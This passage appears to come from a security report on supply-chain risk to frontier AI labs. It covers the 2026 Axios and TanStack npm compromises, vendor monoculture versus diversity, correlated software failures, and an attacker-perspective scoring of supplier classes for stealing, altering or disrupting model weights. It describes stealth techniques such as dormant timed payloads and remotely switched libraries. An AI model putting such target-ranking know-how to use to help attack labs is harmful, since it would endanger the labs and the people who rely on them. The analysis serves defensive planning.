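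Assuming independence is also unrealistic. A public warning protects every lab that has not yet installed the release, so a release that someone finds within an hour may reach no clusters, while one that stays hidden for months may reach most of them. Suppose half of the releases are well hidden and reach each lab with probability 0.9, and the rest are poorly hidden and reach each with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the results are quite different.

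| Chance of reaching each lab | At least one lab | All five labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, independent | 0.194 | 0.006 |
| 0.95, independent | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 for half of releases, 0.1 for the rest | 0.141 | 0.059 |

Correlation makes an attack on at least one lab less likely here, but an attack on all five about nine times as likely.

Labs' chances of being compromised are also correlated because they use some of the same tools with the same default settings. Dependabot, a service that proposes software updates, now waits three days by default before suggesting a new version, according to GitHub, which runs it. An attacker who can stay hidden for four days gets past the delay at every lab that keeps this setting. A fault in the malware can also protect many labs at once. Datadog Security Labs found that the Linux version of one malicious program, spread through a popular library in March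 2026, crashed inside containers, so it would have failed at any lab that ran it in one.

### Axios at OpenAI

That library was Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attackers got in. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The "update" they installed gave the attackers control of the machine and access to the login for publishing Axios.

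The attackers published the first harmful version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders noticed around 01:00 and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted using the maintainer's account. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, removed the harmful versions at 03:15.

In those three hours, an automated build at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this build signed the company's macOS applications, including ChatGPT, and had access to the signing certificate. A thief with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the build's steps ran, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence of harm to its systems or intellectual property.

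OpenAI blamed its own build settings, which used a movable version label and had no release-age delay, a rule that rejects new software versions until they have been public for a set time. A one-day delay would have been enough to block the compromised version.

The first two conditions held at OpenAI, and the third failed because an app-signing job does not need model weights. The attackers appear to have been linked to a state. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the compromised package, reports that Google tied the wider campaign to a North Korean group. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* reaches the same conclusion with medium confidence, and attributes attacks on two other JavaScript packages, debug and chalk, to the same group. AWS thinks the group was after money.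 OpenAI may have been one of many organisations that happened to install the update.

### TanStack at OpenAI

It happened again six weeks later, on 11 May, when attackers used TanStack's release pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 JavaScript packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outsiders found the malicious versions within about 20 minutes.

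The packages carried valid provenance attestations, and SLSA (2026) describes how this was possible. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack, and an unsafe setting let their code run with the project's own permissions. That code put harmful files in a cache of reusable files shared between builds. When TanStack's genuine release build loaded the cache, the harmful code took a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

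The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and release process, so a lab that checked all three would have accepted the packages. According to SLSA, a build platform that met its Build Level 3 rules would have kept the builds' caches apart and blocked this attack, but npm's built-in attestations guarantee only Level 2. Attestations are therefore much less useful against an intruder inside the real pipeline than against an impostor who publishes from somewhere else.

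The one visible warning was that new packages appeared during two release builds that both failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. Standard tools for verifying attestations do not check whether a build failed. TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the tests had passed. As with xz and the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers' own mistake helped expose them.

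The two infected devices at OpenAI had access to code repositories containing certificates for signing its Windows, macOS and iOS products, so the company had to replace its certificates for the second time in two months. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates or harmed its production systems.

OpenAI had sped up its rollout of release-age delays after the Axios incident, but 41 days later some computers, including these two, still did not have them. Even a short delay would have blocked the packages, which outsiders identified in 20 minutes.

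### What other companies disclosed

Mistral (2026), a French AI company, traced its own infection to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. But the attackers published malicious versions of the software libraries that Mistral's customers use. These stayed online for about three hours on each of two registries, npm and PyPI. The nine versions on npm did nothing because they pointed to a missing file, but the one on PyPI stole credentials from Linux machines.

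The criminal group TeamPCP then offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files reportedly included source code for training and fine-tuning models. Mistral said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. If the files were genuine, the attackers did not need to breach a training cluster to get material that could reveal research methods.

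The most detailed account comes from Grafana Labs, a monitoring company rather than an AI lab. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records malicious code running on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first TanStack package went online. Grafana replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later an intruder used it to copy all of the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users.

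Grafana's experience is a reason to treat early reassurances with some caution. OpenAI published its statement on 13 May, two days after the attack, when Grafana also believed it had replaced everything. OpenAI had outside investigators and may well have been right, but stolen keys can stay useful for a long time. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the keys taken through LiteLLM in March still worked in August.

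The attack also spread from one supplier to another. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* traces a break-in at GitHub to the TanStack attack. The malware compromised a developer of Nx, a tool for building software. Attackers then published a harmful version of Nx's extension for the VS Code editor, which infected a GitHub employee's device and gave them access to GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub, which all the major labs use to some extent, said it had no evidence of harm to customers' repositories.

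The Hacker News also listed OpenAI, Mistral and Grafana among the victims of the TanStack compromise, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence that those four were unaffected.

Mercor is the closest case of one supplier's breach affecting several frontier labs. The company provides training data to customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). After intruders got into Mercor through the March LiteLLM release, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects going but began investigating whether its proprietary training data had leaked. The intruders did not need to enter the labs' own networks to put this kind of data at risk, because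 the labs had already given it to Mercor.

### More victims, faster discovery

An attacker who infects more organisations gives more people a chance to notice. Suppose each victim independently discovers the attack with probability q. With n victims:

P(nobody notices) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.001, an attack on five labs stays hidden with probability 0.995. That probability falls to 0.37 with 1,000 victims and to about 0.00005 with 10,000. The attacker's real odds are worse, because security companies also scan public packages before anyone reports a problem.

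An attack can still spread widely before anyone detects it. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that the harmful versions of debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. But machines that install an update that quickly mostly fetch new versions automatically. A lab has good reason not to update its training cluster this way, since an unexpected change could ruin an expensive run. The fastest attacks therefore tend to reach many laptops and build machines but few training clusters.

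To reach clusters, the attacker usually has to stay hidden for weeks. One way is to infect everyone who installs the software but act against very few of them, as the SolarWinds intruders did. AWS describes several methods of this kind. In March 2025 the North Korean group hid code in a small package and set it to run only on an input starting with seven particular digits. Other attackers publish a harmless library that fetches instructions from a server they control. By changing those instructions later, they can make every installed copy harmful at once without publishing a new version.

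The second method largely removes the trade-off between reach and risk of discovery on computers with internet access. It doesn't work on an isolated cluster, where the library cannot contact the server. On such a cluster, the attacker would have to put all the harmful code in the release itself, where reviewers could find it, and that code would have to identify a lab's machines without help from the server. The xz backdoor was self-contained and still went unnoticed for about five weeks.

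An attacker who is discovered also loses access to the supplier. AWS compares a trusted position to an asset that the attacker can use only once. A state that had secretly gained access to NVIDIA or PyTorch would probably be reluctant to risk that access by attacking five labs at once when one or two might give it most of what it wanted.

### Stealing from every lab or stopping every lab

Simultaneous theft is the harder of the two. The attacker has to get data out of every lab, and each lab may limit outgoing traffic differently. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and nearly two days at a tenth of that speed. If one lab notices during that time and warns the others, they can cut their connections. The attacker could avoid this by stealing from the labs one after another, but would then have to hide the harmful code for longer.

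An attacker who only wants to disrupt the labs does not need an outward channel. Harmful code could stay dormant until a set date, then crash machines or delete files everywhere at once. Isolation would not stop code that was already inside, and a warning from the first victim would come too late for the rest. This makes the fourth condition easy to meet. The second matters most, because the code has to be installed in every cluster before that date.

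The TanStack malware could also wipe files if the victim cancelled a stolen token, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). Companies that responded in the usual way, by cancelling tokens before cleaning machines, could have triggered the wipe.

Labs could recover from most such attacks fairly quickly, unless the attacker also destroyed their checkpoints or firmware. Labs would notice the disruption immediately, so a state would have more reason to save such an attack for a crisis than to use it in ordinary times.

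### Which routes could reach all of them?

A malicious software release could plausibly reach ordinary computers at every lab within a day, and the TanStack attack reached at least two AI developers. Most components would be unlikely to reach every training cluster. A harmful NVIDIA driver would miss Google's TPU machines, and a harmful version of PyTorch would miss labs that train with JAX. A basic Linux component would be more likely to reach them all, because every lab runs Linux, but the labs use different versions and update them at different times. That would make it very difficult to steal from all five labs at once. Disrupting them all at once would be more feasible, because code that reached the clusters on different days could still activate on the same day.

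A supplier breach can expose several labs at once without any of them installing anything, as the Mercor breach did with training data. It exposes only what customers have entrusted to that supplier. Google has the widest reach because it runs machines for three rival labs as well as for itself, so an intruder with broad control there might affect four of the five large American labs. The intruder's ability to read their model weights would depend on which models each lab keeps there and who holds the encryption keys.

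A shared flaw usually helps only an attacker who already has a foothold inside each lab. A secret flaw in the Linux kernel could therefore help an attacker at all five labs, but the attacker would still have to break into each one separately. Going by RAND's estimates, a leading cyber power could easily afford to run five such operations in parallel. The risk for the attacker is that one lab catches the intrusion and publishes the flaw, which would give the other four a chance to fix it.

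## Are labs safer with the same vendors or with different ones?

If every lab bought from a different vendor, an attacker would be far less likely to compromise all the labs at once but more likely to compromise at least one, which can help a thief who needs only one lab's weights. Within a single lab, adding a second vendor improves security if an attacker has to defeat both vendors, but weakens it if defeating either is enough.

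### The case against monoculture

In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same product, so one fault affects them all. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) takes the idea from biology, where a population without variety is vulnerable to a single disease. Software makers try to keep every copy of a program identical, so an attack developed on one machine will probably work on thousands of others.

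Forrest and her colleagues wanted each copy of a program to differ in ways its users would never notice, such as where it keeps data in memory, rather than have customers buy from more vendors. To demonstrate this, they changed a compiler to add 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to certain blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack relied on an exact distance between two places in memory.

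They expected such measures to make each attack so expensive that only sites with very valuable information would be worth attacking. That would help most computer users but not frontier labs, which hold such information.

Geer and six other security specialists took up the argument in a 2003 paper about Microsoft. Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the paper was about the effects of Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers, including the effects on national security. A single worm could spread through most of the world's desktops because they shared the same flaws. Accidents can also spread through shared software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines.

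### The replies

One of the seven, Bruce Schneier, later found three weaknesses in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, he noted that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm, for example, reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, he argued that variety is expensive, and that one system secured by experts is much safer than two run by people who know them less well. Third, two or three vendors provide very little variety compared with a natural population, and a network that uses all of them has the weaknesses of each.

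The US Air Force faced this question when it decided to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers. In October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gathered experts to assess the risk. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), gives a different answer for each type of attack.

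| Type of attack | What it exploits | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how somebody set up a machine | Uniform software, because experts can prepare one careful setup |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | Varied software, because one attack then works on fewer machines |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Uniform software, because variety lets an intruder enter through whichever machine is weakest |

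The experts told the Air Force to go ahead, provided that it also randomised its software as Forrest and colleagues had proposed. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended this combination as sensible. The case for it depends on configuration attacks being common. The workshop had no data on that, though its participants suspected that the National Security Agency did.

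Randomisation also has limits. It often turns a break-in into a crash, which is good if the lab fears theft but bad if it fears disruption. It does nothing against a malicious release, because the harmful code is part of the program and runs normally in every randomised copy.

Using the same products as everyone else can also make a lab safer. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that users of the same program watch for attacks together and warn one another. Something like this already happens informally with popular packages, as it did with TanStack. A lab that chooses an obscure product loses most of that help.

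### Five labs, with one vendor or five

Suppose each of five labs has a 0.1 chance of being compromised through its vendor in some period. The number is only an illustration. If all five use the same vendor and its failure exposes all of them, they fall together or not at all. If they use five vendors that fail independently:

P(all five fall) = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

P(at least one falls) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

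| | One shared vendor | Five independent vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five labs fall | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Chance that at least one falls | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Expected number of labs that fall | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose each vendor has an independent 0.1 chance of being breached. Whether five labs share one vendor or each use a different one, the expected number of labs breached is the same, but with different vendors they are much less likely to all be breached at once. A government that fears losing its whole AI industry on one day should therefore prefer five vendors. If several labs have models of similar ability, though, a foreign state may need only one set of weights, and five vendors make it about four times as likely to get one. To keep that chance at 0.1, each of the five vendors would need about a 0.02 chance of being breached.

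An individual lab's risk is 0.1 in both columns, so it has little reason of its own to avoid a vendor that its competitors use, even if doing so would benefit the country.

The table also assumes that the attacker goes after all five vendors, which takes more work than attacking one. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, makes the related point that an attacker's effort grows with the number of different software versions to infect. An attacker who can make only one attempt has a 0.1 chance of success either way, but success means stealing from five labs if they share a vendor and from one if they don't. In that case, using different vendors cuts the expected loss from 0.5 labs to 0.1 without raising the risk of theft.

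That reassurance depends on the vendors being equally secure. If one of the five has a 0.3 chance of failing and the others have 0.05, the average is still 0.1, but an attacker with one attempt will choose the weak vendor and succeed with probability 0.3. The one-attempt limit is more realistic for OC5 operations than for OC4 ones, since a leading cyber power could easily afford five OC4 operations.

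A shared vendor is also a more valuable target, so an attacker may spend more on breaching it. It might therefore need much better security than a vendor with one customer to keep its chance of failure at 0.1.

### One lab with two vendors

If a single lab uses two independent vendors, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, the lab's risk depends on how it arranges them.

If either vendor gives access to the weights: 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

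If an attacker must defeat both: 0.1² = 0.01

If a lab keeps copies of the same model in two clouds, a thief can take whichever copy is easier to reach. If it stores encrypted checkpoints with one company and the keys with another, a thief generally has to breach both. This protects only stored files, since the training machines need both the checkpoints and the keys.

Using different vendors makes a lab safer if an attacker must break into every vendor's system, but less safe if breaking into any one is enough. Which case applies can depend on the attacker's aim. For example, if an attacker has an independent 0.1 chance of compromising each cloud, adding a second cloud that can also run the lab's work raises the risk of theft from 0.1 to 0.19 but lowers the risk of a complete shutdown from 0.1 to 0.01.

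*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a design that runs several automatically altered copies of a program on the same input and watches for differences in behaviour. An attacker then needs one input that compromises all the copies at once. This protects against shared flaws better than against malicious releases, because an attacker who controls the original program may control every copy made from it.

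### Do different products fail independently?

The 0.01 figure is correct only if the two vendors' failures are unrelated. Engineers had hoped failures would be unrelated in N-version programming, a method proposed in the 1970s for systems such as aircraft controls. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

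The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an earlier, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual error rates would have produced only about 127 shared failures.

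The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails when the computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them.

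Variety still helps. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were therefore about 54 times rarer than single-version failures, but they would have been more than 1,900 times rarer if the versions had failed independently.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The broader finding has held up. In *Modeling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field and found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability somewhat,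 but no agreement on how much.

The question has become practical again because language models can produce extra versions of a program with little effort. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions written from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they may well share patterns and mistakes, as the students' programs did.

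### Why failures coincide

A mathematical explanation appeared before the full results of the experiment. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, began from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is:

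P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over all inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the answer if failures are independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so programmers who never communicate will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they struggle with the same inputs.

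For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1, so if two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The actual probability is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, five times as high.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two teams use different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard. The formula becomes:

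P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if A tends to be strong where B is weak. In the same example, each method fails half the time on the fifth of inputs that are hard for it and never on the rest.

| Hard inputs for methods A and B | Covariance | Chance that both fail |
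|---|---|---|
| The same fifth | +0.04 | 0.05 |
| Two fifths that overlap only by chance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two fifths with no overlap | −0.01 | 0 |

Systems built with deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a positive covariance more likely, but notes that the result can be no worse than in Eckhardt and Lee's model. For a buyer, the number of vendors matters less than whether they have different weaknesses.

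These models need care when an attacker causes the failure, because an attacker looks for hard inputs rather than meeting them by chance as ordinary users do. The average pair of student programs failed together on only 13 inputs in a million, but someone who knew one of those inputs could use it to make both fail every time. For security, it matters most whether two products share any weakness that the attacker can find and exploit.

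In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) searched about 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Many pairs of systems had few flaws in common, though closely related systems shared more. The database contains only reported flaws, so it can't show how many secret ones two systems share.

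The study's results are encouraging for organizations that can choose between Windows and OpenBSD, but AI labs run Linux almost everywhere. Linux distributions share most of the kernel, so buying one from Canonical and another from Red Hat gives little protection against a kernel flaw. Using both can help against problems in other software, such as the xz backdoor, which worked on only some distributions.

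### Chips and clouds

An accidental flaw in NVIDIA's driver is unlikely to also appear in Google's TPU software, because separate companies wrote the two for different hardware. But the host computers for both kinds of chip run Linux on processors from a few makers, and labs can use JAX with either chip. A lab that buys three kinds of chip therefore diversifies only some layers of its computing stack.

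If two vendors ship malicious releases at the same time, the cause is more likely to be a shared supplier, such as a code-hosting service or a library built into both products, than a mistake that both vendors' programmers made. Vendors that write entirely different drivers can still be exposed to the same poisoned build tool.

If a lab keeps the same weights on three kinds of chip, each with an independent 0.1 chance of exposing them, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Anthropic is in roughly this position. It also sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to an announcement quoted in mpt.solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now*. This makes commercial sense, since no single supplier could easily provide all the capacity it wants.

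A lab can get much of that benefit with less exposure by limiting which weights it puts on each platform. It could keep an unreleased model on one well-protected platform and use the others for models already on sale. The lab would lose flexibility, because researchers could not use idle chips elsewhere for their most valuable work.

Using different vendors is most worthwhile where one layer of security is supposed to catch the failure of another. A thief who uses a malicious GPU driver still has to get the weights past the equipment that limits outgoing traffic. If the same company supplies both the driver and that equipment, one intrusion might defeat both, and the 0.01 in the earlier calculation rises back towards 0.1. A lab that uses NVIDIA's GPUs and network equipment should therefore consider using another company's equipment to limit outgoing traffic.

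A second kind of chip could also help a lab detect sabotage. The lab could repeat a small sample of training steps on it and compare the results. Rounding differences would prevent an exact match, but a large or consistent gap would be worth investigating. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both platforms in the same way or keep the changes small enough to pass for rounding differences.

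Schneier's point about expertise applies even more strongly to clouds. Three of the five large American labs rent from Google or serve models through it, and a single intrusion would do less damage if each moved to its own site. But if the new sites each had a 0.2 chance of being compromised instead of 0.1, the expected number of compromised labs would double. Another option is to make the shared product safer, for example by formally verifying its code.

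### What three platforms cost Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests how hard it can be to manage a mix of vendors. In August and early September, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic blamed three overlapping errors, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Error | Where it occurred | Effect |
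|---|---|---|
| Faulty routing | Not tied to one kind of chip | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 16% of them in the worst hour |
| Wrong server setting | TPU servers | Corrupted some answers from three models, for up to nine days |
| Compiler error | TPU software | Affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The second error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The third came from a shortcut in the TPU software that sometimes dropped the top-ranked candidate when Claude was choosing the next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

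Using several platforms made the errors harder to diagnose. Each error caused different symptoms on different hardware, which produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports". The company's own tests missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that might have explained it. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record, credits users' detailed reports with helping to find the errors. The routing error began on 5 August, and Anthropic fixed it on 4 September.

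Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. That may be too harsh a reading of this incident. The routing error could have happened with one kind of chip, and a lab that used only TPUs would still have met the other two errors. Using several platforms mainly added more software to test. Willison (2025) noticed from Anthropic's published code that the company used JAX in serving Claude, so a different chip can also bring in a different framework with its own maintainers and updates.

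No attacker was involved, and the errors affected answers to customers, not training. But they show how long a capable lab can take to explain wrong arithmetic, even when the public can see the results. A saboteur who slightly altered one platform's compiler during training might expect to have longer, because customers wouldn't see the errors as they happened.

Using different vendors also limited the damage. The two TPU errors did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the routing error affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

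## Which shared dependencies would a state attacker put first?

A state with a very large budget that wanted model weights would probably put a major cloud's control plane first among the shared dependencies, followed by GPU software. With less money, it would still favour the cloud, but GPU software would come last because NVIDIA is hard to break into. If the state needed only one lab's model, it would probably try the lab's own staff and passwords before any large supplier.

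### What an attacker would weigh

An attacker choosing between suppliers must answer seven main questions. Six roughly match the factors in CARVER, a method US Army special operations forces use to rank targets. The name stands for criticality, accessibility, recuperability, vulnerability, effect and recognizability.

| Question | Nearest CARVER factor |
|---|---|
| How many labs could the attack reach? | Effect |
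| How close would it get to the weights, or to whatever else the attacker wants? | Criticality |
| How hard is the supplier to compromise? | Accessibility and vulnerability |
| How likely is discovery? | Part of accessibility |
| Can the attacker choose the victims? | Recognizability |
| How long would the access or the damage last? | Recuperability |
| Is there a cheaper route? | None |

In *Target Analysis Process*, an appendix to an Army field manual, planners score each possible target from 1 to 10 on every factor, add up the scores and attack the targets with the highest totals first. A target scores 1 or 2 for recuperability if the enemy can repair it the same day, and 9 or 10 if repairs would take a month or more. Defenders can use the same method to find their own weak points. The FDA's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) adapts it for food companies.

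The Army uses CARVER mainly to plan physical attacks, which are meant to stop something working. When the aim is theft, the attacker wants the cluster to keep running and its owners to notice nothing, so the chance of discovery deserves its own score.

NIST's *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) starts from the defender's needs. In its five processes, an organisation agrees on a procedure, ranks its programmes, ranks the systems those programmes need, ranks the components those systems need, and then reviews all the rankings together. For a lab, the programme might be training its next model, the system a training cluster, and the component a GPU driver.

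NIST ranks dependencies by how much their loss or failure would harm the organisation's goals. An attacker may rank them differently. For example, cooling equipment is critical to a training run but of little use to someone who wants to copy the model's weights.

### What RAND's experts thought feasible

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It used their views to score 38 ways of getting closer to a lab's weights, separately for each of five categories of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance of more than 80 percent. The table gives RAND's scores for attacks through suppliers and for some alternatives.

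| Type of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure built into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
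| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first two rows suggest that a leading state can nearly always compromise something a company uses. But they don't distinguish between suppliers, and an attacker could succeed by breaching the weakest one. RAND's score for planting a backdoor in an organisation's access-control products is only 2, even for OC5. Inserting harmful code into a specific product from a large, well-defended company may deserve a score closer to 2.

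A score of 5 also doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model. The scores assume an average technology company with basic security (SL1), and the large labs are presumably better protected. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief get closer to the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to reach them. A theft that required three such attacks, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, would succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

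RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of the experts' opinions rather than a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as using exposed credentials, but agreed much less about supply chains and human intelligence (bribery, extortion and planting agents), so the 5s for states attacking through suppliers are among the less certain scores in the table.

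The low scores for bribery and planted agents do not necessarily contradict RAND's 2026 study of research ideas, in which experts rated human intelligence as highly feasible even for amateurs. Ideas are easier to steal than weights, and the two scales differ. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 participants for yes-or-no judgements and converted the results to a five-point scale, so a high rating mainly shows that many participants thought an attack was feasible.

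### The attacker that SL5 is meant to stop

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard takes as its main threat RAND's top category, OC5, which covers operations with about 1,000 specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues also assume these attackers have a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades.

According to the draft, SL5 will probably matter most for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. States would then have strong reasons to acquire the lab's models or to stop a rival from having them. The draft lists supply-chain compromise as one of several methods, along with insiders, physical intrusion and network attacks. A state would have enough money to use more than one.

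Access to a supplier built up over decades could matter more than an attacker's budget. A state that already had people or hidden software inside a supplier would have done most of the work for an attack long ago. Outsiders cannot know which suppliers have been compromised in this way.

### Scoring six classes of supplier

The scores below are illustrative judgements, not measurements, based on how the components work and on past incidents. They run from 1 to 5, and 5 is best for the attacker on every criterion. The first table covers the five criteria whose scores stay roughly the same whatever the attacker wants.

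| Class of supplier | Labs reached | Ease of compromise | Chance of staying hidden | Choice of victims | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU software | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cloud control plane | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Framework and orchestrator | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Linux component | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Build service | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Developer package | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The reasons are as follows.

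- **GPU software:** Every lab except Google is known to have trained important models on NVIDIA chips. Much of the code is closed, which helps an attacker hide. But the attacker would first have to get into the systems that build and sign it.
- **Cloud control plane:** An intruder can pick out one customer's account and leave the rest alone. A single provider serves only some of the labs, and it can cancel the intruder's access everywhere at once after discovering it.
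- **Framework and orchestrator:** The labs use different ones, and many outsiders read the code. Researchers have shown that an outsider could get into PyTorch's build system, although the project has since tightened its rules.
- **Linux component:** Every lab runs Linux, and a flaw that enters a stable release can stay there for years. The xz backdoor took more than two years to prepare and then lasted about five weeks.
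- **Build service:** Intruders have breached these services repeatedly and can choose whose secrets to use. The access usually ends when customers replace those secrets.
- **Developer package:** Attackers can take over a popular package by deceiving one maintainer, but outsiders often notice within hours.

The remaining criterion is access, meaning how directly the supplier's product would let the attacker steal, alter or disrupt. It counts twice because even an easy attack fails if it doesn't bring the attacker near the goal. Totals can range from 7 to 35.

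| Class of supplier | Theft: access, total | Alteration: access, total | Disruption: access, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU software | 4, **24** | 4, **24** | 5, **26** |
| Cloud control plane | 5, **26** | 3, **22** | 4, **24** |
| Framework and orchestrator | 4, **21** | 5, **23** | 3, **19** |
| Linux component | 3, **23** | 2, **21** | 4, **25** |
| Build service | 2, **20** | 3, **22** | 2, **20** |
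| Developer package | 1, **16** | 2, **18** | 1, **16** |

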